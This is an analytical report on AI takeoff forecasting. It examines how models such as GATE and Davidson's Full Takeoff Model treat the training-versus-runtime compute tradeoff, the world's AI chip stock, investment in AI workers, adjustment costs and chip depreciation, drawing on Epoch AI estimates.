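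If this pattern holds generally, GATE shouldn't use one slope for every task, because runtime compute would replace training fairly efficiently on easier tasks and poorly on the hardest ones. This tradeoff would let AI start automating new tasks much earlier but finish only slightly earlier, so takeoff would last longer than GATE predicts.

### Checking, plateaus and delay

Repeated sampling is much less useful when the checker is unreliable. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and a checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. For every 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct answers and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of accepted answers are correct. More attempts produce more accepted answers, but the share that is correct stays at 17%. If better training made the model right half the time, 95% of the answers accepted by the same checker would be correct, and the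 weaker model can't reach that share through extra sampling.

Without any checker, a developer can still run the model many times and take the most common answer. This removes random mistakes, but if the model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 30% of the time, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

Longer reasoning also stops helping eventually. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off among models from every release period, and in most periods the run that used the most tokens didn't get the highest score. Newer models could generally use more tokens before their scores levelled off, but gains per token didn't consistently rise. Progress by the best of METR's agents on the NanoGPT speedrun slowed in a similar way. In GATE, the exchange rate instead stays the same up to the limit, beyond which extra runtime compute achieves nothing.

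These results mostly cover single attempts at science and mathematics questions. They don't measure repeated sampling, so they can't rule out the much larger gains that Villalobos and Atkinson estimated for work that is easy to check.

Extra reasoning also takes time, which GATE doesn't include. If a task normally takes a million tokens and the model produces 100 tokens a second, the task takes a little under three hours. With 100 times as many tokens in a single chain of reasoning, it takes about 12 days, and with GATE's full multiplier of 100,000 it takes about 32 years. Compute would also grow faster than the number of tokens because the context would be longer.

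Running 100,000 separate attempts at once would still take under three hours, given enough chips. At the largest multipliers, most of the extra runtime compute therefore has to go into parallel attempts or searches. These can replace a large amount of training only when the developer can quickly and reliably recognise a good answer.

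## Counting the compute available and dividing it between training and running

The worker counts in earlier sections assume every chip in the $100 billion purchase runs AI workers. A real AI company would use many of those chips to train models and test ideas, so it would have fewer workers. The worldwide count also depends on how many chips exist and what their owners do with them.

### The world's chips

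Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running by then, or about 12 million if it takes six. At rated speed, 16 million H100s supply 5e29 FLOP/year.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and its data start in 2022 at the earliest. Leaving out older chips makes little difference, because sales have grown so fast that the last two years account for most of the stock.

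The stock roughly tripled in 2025. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the compute added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from sixfold in 2023. If additions keep growing at that rate, the total stock will eventually grow 2.5-fold a year too. Multiplying the end-2025 figure by 2.5 gives about 50 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2026, or 1.6e30 FLOP/year. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents in a single quarter of 2026, nearly two thirds of the example's purchase.

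*GATE* starts its simulation in early 2025 with 1e28 FLOP/year. Dividing the 2025 sales total by three gives about 6.7 million H100 equivalents a year earlier, or 2e29 FLOP/year, which is 20 times GATE's figure. Installation delays and idle chips explain some of the gap but not most of it. GATE's figure is close to the capacity of OpenAI alone, which had about 386,000 H100 equivalents, or 1.2e28 FLOP/year, at the end of 2024. If the stock triples each year, a starting value 20 times too low puts the simulation's compute nearly three years behind.

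However, much of the world's stock does nothing like the work of an AI employee. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates for five leading developers at the end of 2025:

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
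| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million chips, or 38% of the 16 million in operation. Other chips run Instagram's recommendation software, image generators, or models from smaller companies. A takeoff model that counts every chip as available for AI workers estimates how many the world could run if owners gave up these uses.

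The leading developers' share is rising. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's. Epoch AI considers a case where two companies together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. They would have about 80% within five years. After that they couldn't grow much faster than the total, so a modeller shouldn't extend a single company's fourfold growth for a decade.

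### Why FLOP alone misstates capacity

H100 equivalents compare chips by their peak arithmetic speed, which is a poor guide to how many AI agents the chips can run. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic (calculations with low-precision numbers) grew only 2.6-fold. The first figure uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Li designed to account for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s.

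Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how fast the world's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. These chips come in racks of 72 and made up about 40% of the world's AI chip stock, measured in FLOP/s, at the end of 2025. Arithmetic speed limits how fast a rack can process a prompt, and memory speed usually limits how fast it can write the answer. For each token of the answer, the rack takes 0.87 milliseconds to read the model's 500 gigabytes of parameters, no matter how many users share that read.

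With prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, a GB200 rack has to serve about 870 users at once before arithmetic becomes the limit, compared with about 130 users for prompts of 25,000 tokens. Epoch AI then adjusted its calculation to fit 111 real test runs, in which the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed.

The table converts the results into workers, at 100 tokens a second each.

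| Tokens in each prompt | Answer tokens per second, all GB200s and GB300s | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 200 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 60 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 5 million |

The chips and the model are the same in every row, but the number of workers varies 40-fold. A chatbot answering short questions is close to the first row, while an agent that keeps a large program in view as it edits one part is closer to the last.

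Newer chips improve more in some respects than in others. A GB300 rack does 50% more 4-bit arithmetic than a GB200 rack and has about 50% more memory, but reads that memory no faster. For work limited by memory speed, the GB300's higher FLOP rating overstates the improvement.

A modeller who counts compute in FLOP can include Li's result by lowering R, the runtime compute per worker, by a factor of about 1.8 for that year (4.6 divided by 2.6). Repeating this every year would be a mistake, because once memory has improved enough, arithmetic becomes the limit again and capacity can grow only as fast as FLOP/s. In Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate, memory speed was growing 4.1-fold a year and arithmetic 3.4-fold, and the arithmetic rate closely matched the growth of token supply for both short and long prompts.

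### How AI companies use their compute

Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development (R&D) in 2025. In 2024, more than half went to R&D.

"Research and development" covers much more than training the models OpenAI releases. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* points out that, before a final run, companies use compute for experiments at various scales, synthetic training data, and models they never release.

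Recent final training runs look small next to the companies' total compute. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. Anthropic's chips at the end of 2025 could do 1e26 FLOP in about a day at their rated speed, or in about three days at a third of that speed. The largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for Grok 4, took about 5e26 FLOP.

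A takeoff model that divides compute only into training and running can therefore overestimate the size of training runs. Suppose a modeller assigns half of Anthropic's chips to training, treats a year of their work as one training run, and assumes they operate at a third of their rated speed. The result is about 6e27 FLOP, more than 60 times larger than most of the runs Kaplan describes. The modeller would then conclude that the company has far more advanced models than it does. Experiments need their own share of the compute. They mainly produce better software, which raises the effective compute of later training runs without those runs using more physical compute.

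The Full Takeoff Model separates compute for training AIs from compute for running them, but Davidson sets the shares by hand. After the world "wakes up" to AI, the share of global compute in the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap, and is about 10% within a few years. The share that runs AIs working on software research rises to about 20%.

### The best split

Epoch AI has a simple argument for how a developer should divide compute between training and running a model. It makes two assumptions. Running twice as many copies of the same model doubles output, and developers can always exchange training for runtime compute at a constant tradeoff slope, *m* (Epoch AI calls it *c*). If T is training compute and I is runtime compute, output is then proportional to

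I × T^m

This follows from the two assumptions. If the developer cuts training compute from T units to one, then by the second assumption it needs T^m times as much runtime compute to produce the same output. The original model with I units of runtime compute therefore produces as much as the model trained on one unit would with I × T^m units, and by the first assumption output is proportional to that number.

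Now fix the total compute and give a share *s* of it to training. Output is proportional to (1 − *s*) × *s*^m, which is highest when

s = m / (1 + m)

Increasing runtime compute by 1% raises output by 1%, while increasing training compute by 1% raises it by *m*%. The developer should therefore make the training budget *m* times as large as the runtime budget, so training gets half of the compute at *m* = 1 and two thirds at *m* = 2.

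Epoch AI gives an example in which *m* = 1 and a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for running. Training ten times longer would let the developer run the model with a tenth of the compute. Users would notice no difference, but total compute would fall from 101 units to 20.

The evidence in the last section put *m* between about 0.7 and 2.3 for the first tenfold exchange, which makes the best training share between 41% and 70%. Small departures from the best split reduce output only slightly. A developer that divides its compute evenly when *m* is 2 still gets 84% of the greatest possible output, but one that puts only 10% into training when *m* is 1 gets 36%. The best split would be as lopsided as ten to one only if *m* were at least 10 or at most 0.1, and none of the measurements is close to either value.

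In the example, *m* = 1 leaves 5e28 FLOP/year for running models. Under the brain anchor, that supports 1.6 million workers instead of 3.2 million. At *m* = 2, the remaining compute supports about 1.1 million.

The formula compares the compute used to train a model with all the compute used to run it before its developer replaces it. A model that stays in service for three years justifies a larger training run than one that lasts six months. Before they train a model, developers also have to guess how popular it will be.

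Companies' actual choices don't provide a clean test. An earlier check by Epoch AI used a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. At the time, training a leading model took around 10 trillion tokens, each needing about three times as much compute as a generated token, so training used about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. That is close to a year's output, which fits *m* = 1. OpenAI's even split in 2025 is less clear support, because most of its research half probably went to experiments rather than final training runs. The formula still applies to research and training together if doubling their combined compute doubles the effective compute behind the model. If experiments have diminishing returns, the best share for research is lower.

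The formula also treats the world as one developer with one model. If five companies of equal size each train their own model instead, each has a fifth of the training compute, and total output falls by a factor of 5^m. The world then gets a fifth of the output that the same chips would produce under one company if *m* = 1, and a twenty-fifth if *m* = 2. GATE assumes a single planner, which avoids this duplicated training, so its AI workforce is larger than a competitive industry would have with the same chips and methods.

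### Why twice the compute can more than double output

Doubling all compute doubles both I and T, so output rises by a factor of 2^(1+*m*), which is 4 at *m* = 1 and 8 at *m* = 2. Output more than doubles because the company can run twice as many copies and every copy benefits from the larger training run, which Epoch AI calls "train once, deploy many". Doubling the number of human workers, by contrast, doesn't make each of them better educated.

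Human economies can also have increasing returns, because more people make more discoveries and everyone can use them. Epoch AI argues that AI workers would benefit from this as well as from shared training, so it considers the case for increasing returns stronger in an economy run mostly by AI.

Epoch AI says the argument needs training and runtime compute to replace each other only while the ratio between them stays within fixed limits, in reply to the objection that they can do so only over a few orders of magnitude. A developer can cut training a little, make up for it with more runtime compute, and then run fewer copies to restore the original ratio. Each round leaves the company with less of both kinds of compute and reduces output by a larger proportion. Repeating the steps in reverse shows that increasing compute raises output by a larger proportion, even though each step exchanges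 only a little of one kind of compute for the other.

Training can't keep making models more efficient forever, because every product takes some minimum amount of computation. However well trained, a model would need at least about one FLOP to generate an original token. Beyond some amount of training, a model is as efficient at a given task as it will ever be, and doubling the compute then only doubles the output.

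GATE's formula for R includes this limit. Take a task that calls for a training run of 1e32 FLOP, with *m* = 2 and the runtime multiplier at its cap of 100,000. AI can first do the task when the largest training run reaches about 3.2e29 FLOP. As the largest run grows 316-fold from there, R falls by a factor of 100,000. If runtime compute also grows 316-fold, the number of workers on the task rises about 30 million times. Further growth in compute adds workers only in proportion. GATE's extra returns therefore come in a burst as the runtime compute needed for each task falls, and they continue across the economy only while new tasks remain.

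The assumption that twice as many copies do twice the work also overstates the gain for research. The AI Futures Model applies an exponent of about 0.5 to coding labor, which would reduce the fourfold gain at *m* = 1 to twofold and cancel the increasing returns. A fall in the price of the AIs' output would further reduce the gain in economic value.

Epoch AI illustrates the effect on growth with an economy whose only product is computer chips, made by AIs running on chips. Half of the chips train models and half run the AIs that make more chips, with *m* = 1. Whenever the stock of chips and the accumulated training compute both double, the growth rate doubles. With Epoch AI's starting values, the stock initially grows at 50% per unit of time and would become infinite after π (about 3.1) units. Something must prevent this, but the model leaves out the obvious candidates by assuming that chips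 never wear out, nothing else is scarce, and old training counts as much as recent training.

### Spreading runtime compute across tasks

After setting aside compute for training, GATE's planner has to divide the rest among the tasks that AI can do. The planner gets the most output when one more FLOP would add the same amount on every task. With an elasticity of substitution σ, the value of one extra worker on a task is proportional to N^(−1/σ), where N is the number already there. That worker costs R. Setting value in proportion to cost gives

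N ∝ R^(−σ)

The compute on each task is N × R, so it is proportional to R^(1−σ). Suppose one task needs 1,000 times as much compute per worker as another, and σ is two thirds. The first task gets a hundredth as many workers but ten times as much compute. When σ is close to zero, all tasks get nearly equal numbers of workers, and when σ is 1, they all get the same amount of compute.

This makes a large difference with GATE's default requirements. Equal staffing gave 2.1 million workers on the example's chips and put 87% of the compute into the hardest tenth of tasks. Under the planner's rule, that tenth takes only half. Output is then as high as if 33 million workers were spread evenly over the tasks. (This again assumes that σ is two thirds, that AI does everything and that all the chips run workers.)

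The sixteenfold gain comes from putting huge numbers of AIs on the tasks that need the least compute, where GATE's values for R are least believable. If the easiest task needed only a thousand times less compute than the hardest, as the square-root rule suggests, the gain would be much smaller. The rule also assumes that any chip can switch to any task at once and that the planner knows the value of each task. A company with a contract to answer customers' emails can't move its chips to drug design whenever that becomes worth more.

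### When runtime compute is scarce

Davidson writes that runtime compute is "rarely a bottleneck to automation". This follows from his estimates that fully capable AI would take 1e36 FLOP to train and 1e16 FLOP/s to run. The training compute would be enough to run 3 trillion AI workers for a year, nearly 900 for every person in the world's labor force.

If training took only 1e26 FLOP and each worker still needed 1e16 FLOP/s, the same division would give about 320 workers. The next table also shows what happens if R follows the square-root rule instead, at 100 tokens a second.

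| Compute needed for training, in FLOP | Workers for a year, at 1e16 FLOP/s each | Workers for a year, under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1e26 | 320 | 17,000 |
| 1e28 | 32,000 | 170,000 |
| 1e36 | 3.2 trillion | 1.7 billion |

The middle row shows why Davidson makes an exception for training requirements below about 1e28 FLOP. At that level, the training compute could run about as many AIs as there are people working on software for leading AI systems, a number he puts in the tens of thousands. AI would then add to the research staff without overwhelming it.

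In the last column, workers are less abundant for the largest training runs and less scarce for the smallest, because a model that takes less training is usually smaller and needs less compute to run. Under the rule, even a 1e36 FLOP training run could support fewer workers than the world has now. Davidson's two estimates are consistent only if training takes far more compute than the model's size implies, for instance because the AI has to learn from tasks that each take months.

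Developers can run AI workers on more compute than they used for training, so the world's chip stock gives a fairer test. If better software has cut Davidson's runtime requirement tenfold since 2020, to 1e15 FLOP/s, each worker needs one H100 at rated speed. The chips in operation at the end of 2025 could run 16 million workers able to do anything, and OpenAI could run about 870,000 on half of its chips. Both numbers are far larger than the AI research workforce. Davidson's claim therefore holds for AI research even if training takes little compute, though experiments could still run short of compute.

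If training fully capable AI takes relatively little compute, there won't be enough chips to staff the whole economy when it arrives. At one H100 per AI worker, matching the world's 3.6 billion workers would take about 225 times the chips in operation at the end of 2025. If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year, reaching that number would take six years. So if a lab found a way to train such an AI tomorrow with 1e26 FLOP, the model could do every cognitive job, but the lab would have far too few chips to fill all those jobs. This shortage doesn't arise in Davidson's best-guess scenario, because the world has to build an immense stock of chips before it can train the model.

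Kaplan's figures for Claude are in physical FLOP, while Davidson's 1e36 is in FLOP with 2020 software. If software efficiency doubled every two and a half years, 1e26 FLOP in 2026 would be worth about 5e26 in 2020 terms. If the compute needed for a given result halved every nine months, the fastest rate that GATE cites, it would be worth about 2.6e28. Even the higher figure is about 4,000 times less than the 1e32 that Davidson expects AI to need for 20% of cognitive tasks. But Anthropic's Opus 5.5 solved nearly all the physics problems in *TheoPhysEval*. If Opus 5.5 was among the models trained with less than 1e26 FLOP, Davidson's training requirements may be too high, at least for similar work. With lower requirements, automation would arrive sooner, but fewer AI workers would be available when it did.

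The effect of software progress on the number of workers depends on how much it improves training and how much it improves running. Suppose algorithms become a thousand times more efficient at both. The 1e36 FLOP run then takes 1e33 physical FLOP, each worker needs 1e13 FLOP/s, and the training compute still supports 3 trillion workers, with a thousandth of the chips. If running efficiency improves only tenfold, the same run supports 32 billion. In the estimates by Gundlach and colleagues and in *GATE*, running efficiency improves a little faster than training efficiency, which would make workers more plentiful relative to training.

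Customers already find runtime compute scarce. Epoch AI cites an estimate that AI providers process about 5 billion tokens a second, including prompts and answers, a total growing around tenfold a year. Supply for a model of fixed size is growing only 3.4-fold a year. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. This is consistent with Davidson's claim, which is about replacing people rather than meeting all demand for tokens.

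Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models. That is more than a hundred times the 16 million brain-equivalents the chips could run at the end of 2025. A takeoff model could use either figure, but the 2 billion agents can replace people only on tasks that a cheap model does well.

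## Modelling how investment increases the number of AI workers

The worker counts so far are for a single moment. How fast the number of AI workers grows depends mainly on the share of output that a society invests and the cost of each extra worker.

### Computers that can do people's jobs

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), took a standard growth model and let computers do workers' jobs. With Hanson's numbers, output is

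Y = A × L^0.25 × K^0.5 × M^0.02

where A is the level of technology, L is labor, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. Labor is the number of people plus the number of machine workers. The human population grows by 1.5% a year however much anyone invests, but investors can buy as many machine workers as they want at the price of a computer.

While computers are expensive, nobody buys machine workers, because the wage a machine worker would earn is too low to repay the investment. Once computers are cheap enough, investors buy machine workers until the wage only just covers their cost. From then on, investment increases labor just as it increases other capital.

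Hanson assumes that technology improves by 1% a year and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of 34.7% a year. Steady growth before and after investors start to buy machine workers is then

(1% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.02 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3%

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

Output therefore doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years. The number of machine workers grows even faster, about 2.2-fold a year, because investment rises each year while computers get cheaper. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, though people who own a steady share of the capital can still get richer.

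These results don't require machines to do every job. If people keep some jobs because customers want a human, and those jobs retain a fifth of labor's original weight in production, output doubles every 27 months. Hanson also considers a version in which computers take over jobs gradually. If people's advantage over computers is three times as large at the 75th percentile of jobs as at the 25th, and output per person grows by 22% a year, machines could go from doing 25% of jobs to 75% in four years.

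The exponents in Hanson's formula add up to 0.77, so doubling every input less than doubles output. The acceleration therefore depends on computers becoming cheaper. If their price stopped falling, the second calculation would give growth of about 4.3%, the same rate as before machine workers. Hanson also assumes that computers never wear out and that manufacturers can deliver any number of them immediately.

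### Erdil and Besiroglu's equation

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, get rapid growth even with constant computer prices and no technological progress. Their model has only labor and capital, and doubling both doubles output:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Labor again includes people and AI workers. It changes each year by

s × f × Y / c − δ × L

where s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests, f is the share of that investment that goes into AI, c is the cost of one worker-equivalent, and δ is the share of the stock lost each year. If a country invests $100 billion in AI, each worker costs $30,000 and a million existing workers' worth of chips wear out, the workforce grows by about 2.3 million.

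To find how cheap a worker has to be for the economy to grow by 30% a year, Erdil and Besiroglu ignore the losses. Long-run growth is then fastest when 70% of investment goes into AI and 30% into other capital. If W is the total value of both stocks, L is 0.7W/c and K is 0.3W. Substituting these into the formula for output gives

Y = 0.54 × A × W / c^0.7

Each year W increases by s × Y, so its growth rate is s × Y/W, which equals 0.54 × A × s / c^0.7. Output grows at the same rate.

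The value of A comes from the American economy in 2019, when 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital produced about $20 trillion. This makes A about 2,337 and the growth rate 1,262 × s / c^0.7. For growth of at least 0.3, c^0.7 can be at most 4,207 × s, and raising both sides to the power 10/7 gives

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

Erdil and Besiroglu then estimate c from Carlsmith's figure for the brain, 3e22 FLOP/year. At 2e18 FLOP/year per dollar, a worker costs $15,000. The condition becomes s^(10/7) ≥ 0.1, so the economy has to save about 20% of its output. Western countries have saved at about this rate, and several East Asian countries have saved much more.

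If a worker costs ten times as much, or $150,000, growth of 30% requires a saving rate of 100%, which would leave nothing to consume. At a saving rate of 20%, growth would be 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that rapid growth looks unlikely at current prices if matching the brain takes 1e16 FLOP/s, but they expect cheaper hardware to solve the problem. If prices halve every two and a half years, as they assume, a tenfold fall takes about eight years. At the 49% annual improvement that Epoch AI measured from 2023 to 2025, it takes under six years.

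The next table applies the threshold to the earlier estimates of R, at GATE's price of one dollar for 1e18 FLOP/year.

| Estimate of R | Chips for one worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth | The same at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token method | $630 | 2% | 7% |
| Brain anchor | $32,000 | 34% | Over 100% |
| GATE, every task staffed equally | $48,000 | 45% | Over 100% |
| GATE, hardest task | $1 million | Over 100% | Over 100% |

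The model requires workers who can replace people in every job. The token method doesn't describe such workers, so the first row doesn't show that explosive growth would be easy to reach. For the other rows, a plausible correction for how well chips perform in practice is enough to rule out 30% growth at these prices.

The costs also leave out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention that an industrial robot system costs about $100,000. If every AI worker needed one, a worker would cost $115,000 and the required saving rate would be 83%. Many jobs don't need a robot, but the average cost per worker has to include robots for the jobs that do.

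The 30% is a long-run rate, and growth in the model starts much higher. If the United States put all its investment (20% of its $20 trillion output, or $4 trillion) into AI in the first year, it could buy 267 million AI workers at $15,000 each. That is more than the existing workforce, and output would rise by about 90%. Growth would then slow as machinery and buildings became scarce relative to labor, settling at 30% only when the country had about 60 AI workers for each current human worker.

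### The price of a worker and the yearly cost

In the accumulation equation, c has to be the price of the chips that can do one person's work for as long as they last. Investment buys these chips once, and they remain in the stock L. The yearly cost of a worker is a different quantity, which includes electricity, interest on the purchase, and the value the chips lose during the year.

Erdil and Besiroglu describe c as the cost of building an AI worker in some places and the cost of running one in others, and their calculation mixes the two. They assume that an H100 costs $30,000, runs for three years at 40% of a rated 4e15 FLOP/s, and uses another $30,000 of energy. One chip then does the work of 1.6 brains. These assumptions give three possible costs:

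| What the figure covers | Cost per worker | Saving rate needed for 30% growth |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | $18,750 | 23% |
| The chip and three years of energy, paid at the start | $37,500 | 38% |
| One year of work, with both costs spread over three years | $12,500 | 18% |

The published $15,000 lies between the first and third figures. The first is closest to the correct input for the equation, so the mistake changes the result only slightly here. The energy bill is also far too high. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and according to Epoch AI, a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, this costs about $1,200 a year, or $3,700 over three years. But Epoch AI also notes that chip prices leave out the substantial costs of servers, networking and buildings, which belong in the purchase price.

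Hanson's model gives a way to convert a purchase price into a yearly cost. Before any allowance for wear, a computer must earn

(interest rate + yearly rate of price decline) × price

The price decline counts as a cost because an investor who waits a year could buy the same computer for less. With 5% interest and prices that halve every two years, a $30,000 computer has to earn about $12,000 a year to break even.

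If a modeller mistakes that $12,000 for the purchase price, the $100 billion in the example appears to buy 8.3 million workers instead of 3.3 million, and the growth rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula comes out 1.9 times too high. The opposite mistake is to treat the purchase price as a yearly cost, which makes the workforce too small. If a company spends $100 billion a year for three years and its chips keep working, it has 10 million workers at the end. A modeller who thinks each worker costs $30,000 every year would count only 3.3 million.

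The opposite mistake also makes automation look unprofitable when it isn't. An employer might reject a $100,000 machine because the person it would replace earns $50,000 a year. By Hanson's formula, the machine costs only about $40,000 a year, so it would save money.

A company that rents chips pays for them every year but never owns them. At $2 an hour, an H100 costs $17,520 a year to rent, so $100 billion is enough to rent 5.7 million H100s for one year but to buy only 3.3 million. Rental prices are therefore useful for calculating how many AI workers can run this year, but modelling how the stock of chips accumulates requires purchase prices.

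### The cost of expanding quickly

Even at 1.6 workers per chip, running the 267 million workers in Erdil and Besiroglu's first year would require about 167 million H100s. That is about eight times the world's total sales up to the end of 2025, so an order of this size would take much longer than a year to fill and would raise the price.

Erdil and Besiroglu test the effect of delay by assuming that actual investment follows planned investment with a lag, and they conclude that growth falls only slightly. By their formulas, an economy that would otherwise grow by 30% a year grows by 24% with an average lag of one year and 21% with two. With a two-year lag, the economy would have to save 32% of its output instead of 20% to grow by 30%. They leave out the effect of demand on chip prices.

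*GATE* represents that effect with an adjustment cost, an extra charge that rises with the speed of expansion. Let *z* be the compute added per year as a share of the existing stock. The cost of each new unit, as a multiple of its frictionless price, is then on average

((1 + a×z)^χ − 1) / (χ×a×z)

The timescale *a* is 2 years by default. Epoch AI bases it on a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. The exponent χ sets how steeply the charge rises. Its default is 4, twice the exponent GATE uses for ordinary capital, because AI chips depend on specialised equipment and materials that are hard to produce in larger quantities.

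| Compute added per year, as a share of the stock | Cost as a multiple of the frictionless price |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 |
| 25% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 3.8 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 39 |

Adding compute equal to the whole stock in one year therefore costs ten times the frictionless price. At 1e18 FLOP/year per dollar, the frictionless price of GATE's starting stock of 1e28 FLOP/year is $10 billion. If the $100 billion in the example were the only spending that year, it would buy another 1e28 FLOP/year instead of 1e29. Under the brain anchor, the added compute would support 320,000 workers instead of 3.2 million. Doubling the spending to $200 billion, GATE's default for the first year, would increase the additions by only 28%.

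This effect is so severe largely because the starting stock is low. If the starting stock were the 2e29 FLOP/year implied by chip sales up to the end of 2024, the same $100 billion would buy about 5e28 FLOP/year, half the frictionless amount.

Adjustment costs matter much less for steady growth than for a sudden build-up. If the AI workforce grows by 30% a year, the multiple is 2.3, which raises Erdil and Besiroglu's cost per worker from $15,000 to about $35,000 and the required saving rate from 20% to about 36%. At that growth rate, however, output could not nearly double in the first year.

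The GATE paper also gives a misleading example of its own formula. It states that with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, investing 100% of the stock per year loses around 70% of the money to adjustment costs. Under the equation, about 27% is lost and 73% turns into compute. A user who relied on the paper's description to choose settings would make expansion much cheaper than they intended.

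### Comparing the formula with recent purchases

Recent chip sales provide a test of these defaults. According to Epoch AI's quarterly figures, annual spending on AI chips rose 63%, from about $120 billion in 2024 to $196 billion in 2025, in constant 2025 dollars. Chips bought in 2025 had 91% better performance per dollar, so buyers got about 3.1 times as much new compute as the year before. Better chips contributed slightly more to this increase than higher spending did.

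The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled during 2025. For a stock that triples at a steady rate, *z* is about 1.1, because each month's additions are compared with a stock that has already grown. At that rate, GATE's default multiple is about 12. If the prices buyers paid were the frictionless ones, the formula would put the cost of 2025's chips at about $2.3 trillion instead of $196 billion.

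Buyers may already have been paying a premium because of the rush, so the frictionless price may have been lower. Google's own chips allow a rough estimate of how much lower. At the end of 2025, its TPU v6e offered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Google pays roughly what its chips cost to procure, whereas Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's profit margin. Some of that margin would probably remain if demand grew slowly. Even if the whole difference were a premium for fast growth, the multiple would be 2.5 instead of 12.

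GATE would also count this premium twice. It treats the H100's market price as the frictionless price and adds the adjustment cost on top, but buyers paid that market price during a period of very fast growth, so it would already include the premium.

Another problem is that GATE measures expansion in FLOP/year. If a factory makes the same number of chips as last year but each is twice as powerful, *z* doubles and the charge rises, although nobody had to build another factory. Valuing the stock at what buyers paid for it removes most of this effect. Epoch AI's sales data suggest that buyers spent about $170 billion on AI chips from 2022 to the end of 2024, and that purchases in 2025 brought the total to about $365 billion. Measured this way, *z* is about 0.77 and the multiple is 6.6, which is still far more than the evidence supports.

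Sales of a single type of chip support the same conclusion. Nvidia sold about 890,000 H100s and H200s in 2023 and 2.7 million in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the price nevertheless fell from $30,000 to $28,000. Some of the extra chips replaced Nvidia's older A100s, but there were too few A100s to explain the increase.

The gentlest settings GATE allows, an exponent of 3 and a timescale of one year, give a multiple of 2.5 when the stock triples in a year. They fit these purchases much better than the defaults and would let the modelled workforce grow faster in the early years.

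These figures don't rule out steep costs when demand rises suddenly. Manufacturers may have started building their 2025 capacity years in advance because they expected sales to grow. GATE's formula depends only on the current rate of expansion, so it gives the same cost for planned growth as for an unexpected order. If AI suddenly became able to do most jobs, the resulting demand would be closer to an unexpected order, and the default exponent of 4 may be more realistic.

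Costs may also rise as AI takes up more of the economy. Epoch AI wrote in 2026 that capital spending on AI was already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that building compute faster would require dramatic economic changes. If spending on chips alone kept growing by 63% a year, it would not reach $4 trillion a year until about 2031. Erdil and Besiroglu's model allows that much investment in its first year.

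## Accounting for worn-out chips and outdated hardware and models

The accumulation equation in the last section subtracts the AI workers lost each year, but Erdil and Besiroglu's growth threshold leaves that term out. *GATE* assumes that AI chips depreciate by 30% a year, compared with 6.5% for ordinary capital. At 30% a year, only about a third of the computing power in the example's $100 billion purchase would remain after three years, enough to support 1.1 million workers under the brain anchor instead of 3.2 million. The evidence suggests that chips fail at a much lower rate, and that *GATE*'s figure conflates two kinds of loss.

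### Failed chips, cheaper chips and better models

Most AI chips, including the H100, are graphics processing units (GPUs). Physical depreciation occurs when a GPU fails permanently and its computing power is lost. A working GPU can also lose value because newer ones do more for the same money. This economic depreciation, or obsolescence, doesn't reduce the number of operations the GPU performs per second.

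A model can become outdated too, although its parameters never wear out. When a company switches to a better model, it can usually run the new one on the chips it already has. Its runtime compute stays the same, and only R, the compute each worker needs, changes. The company loses the benefit of the compute that trained the old model.

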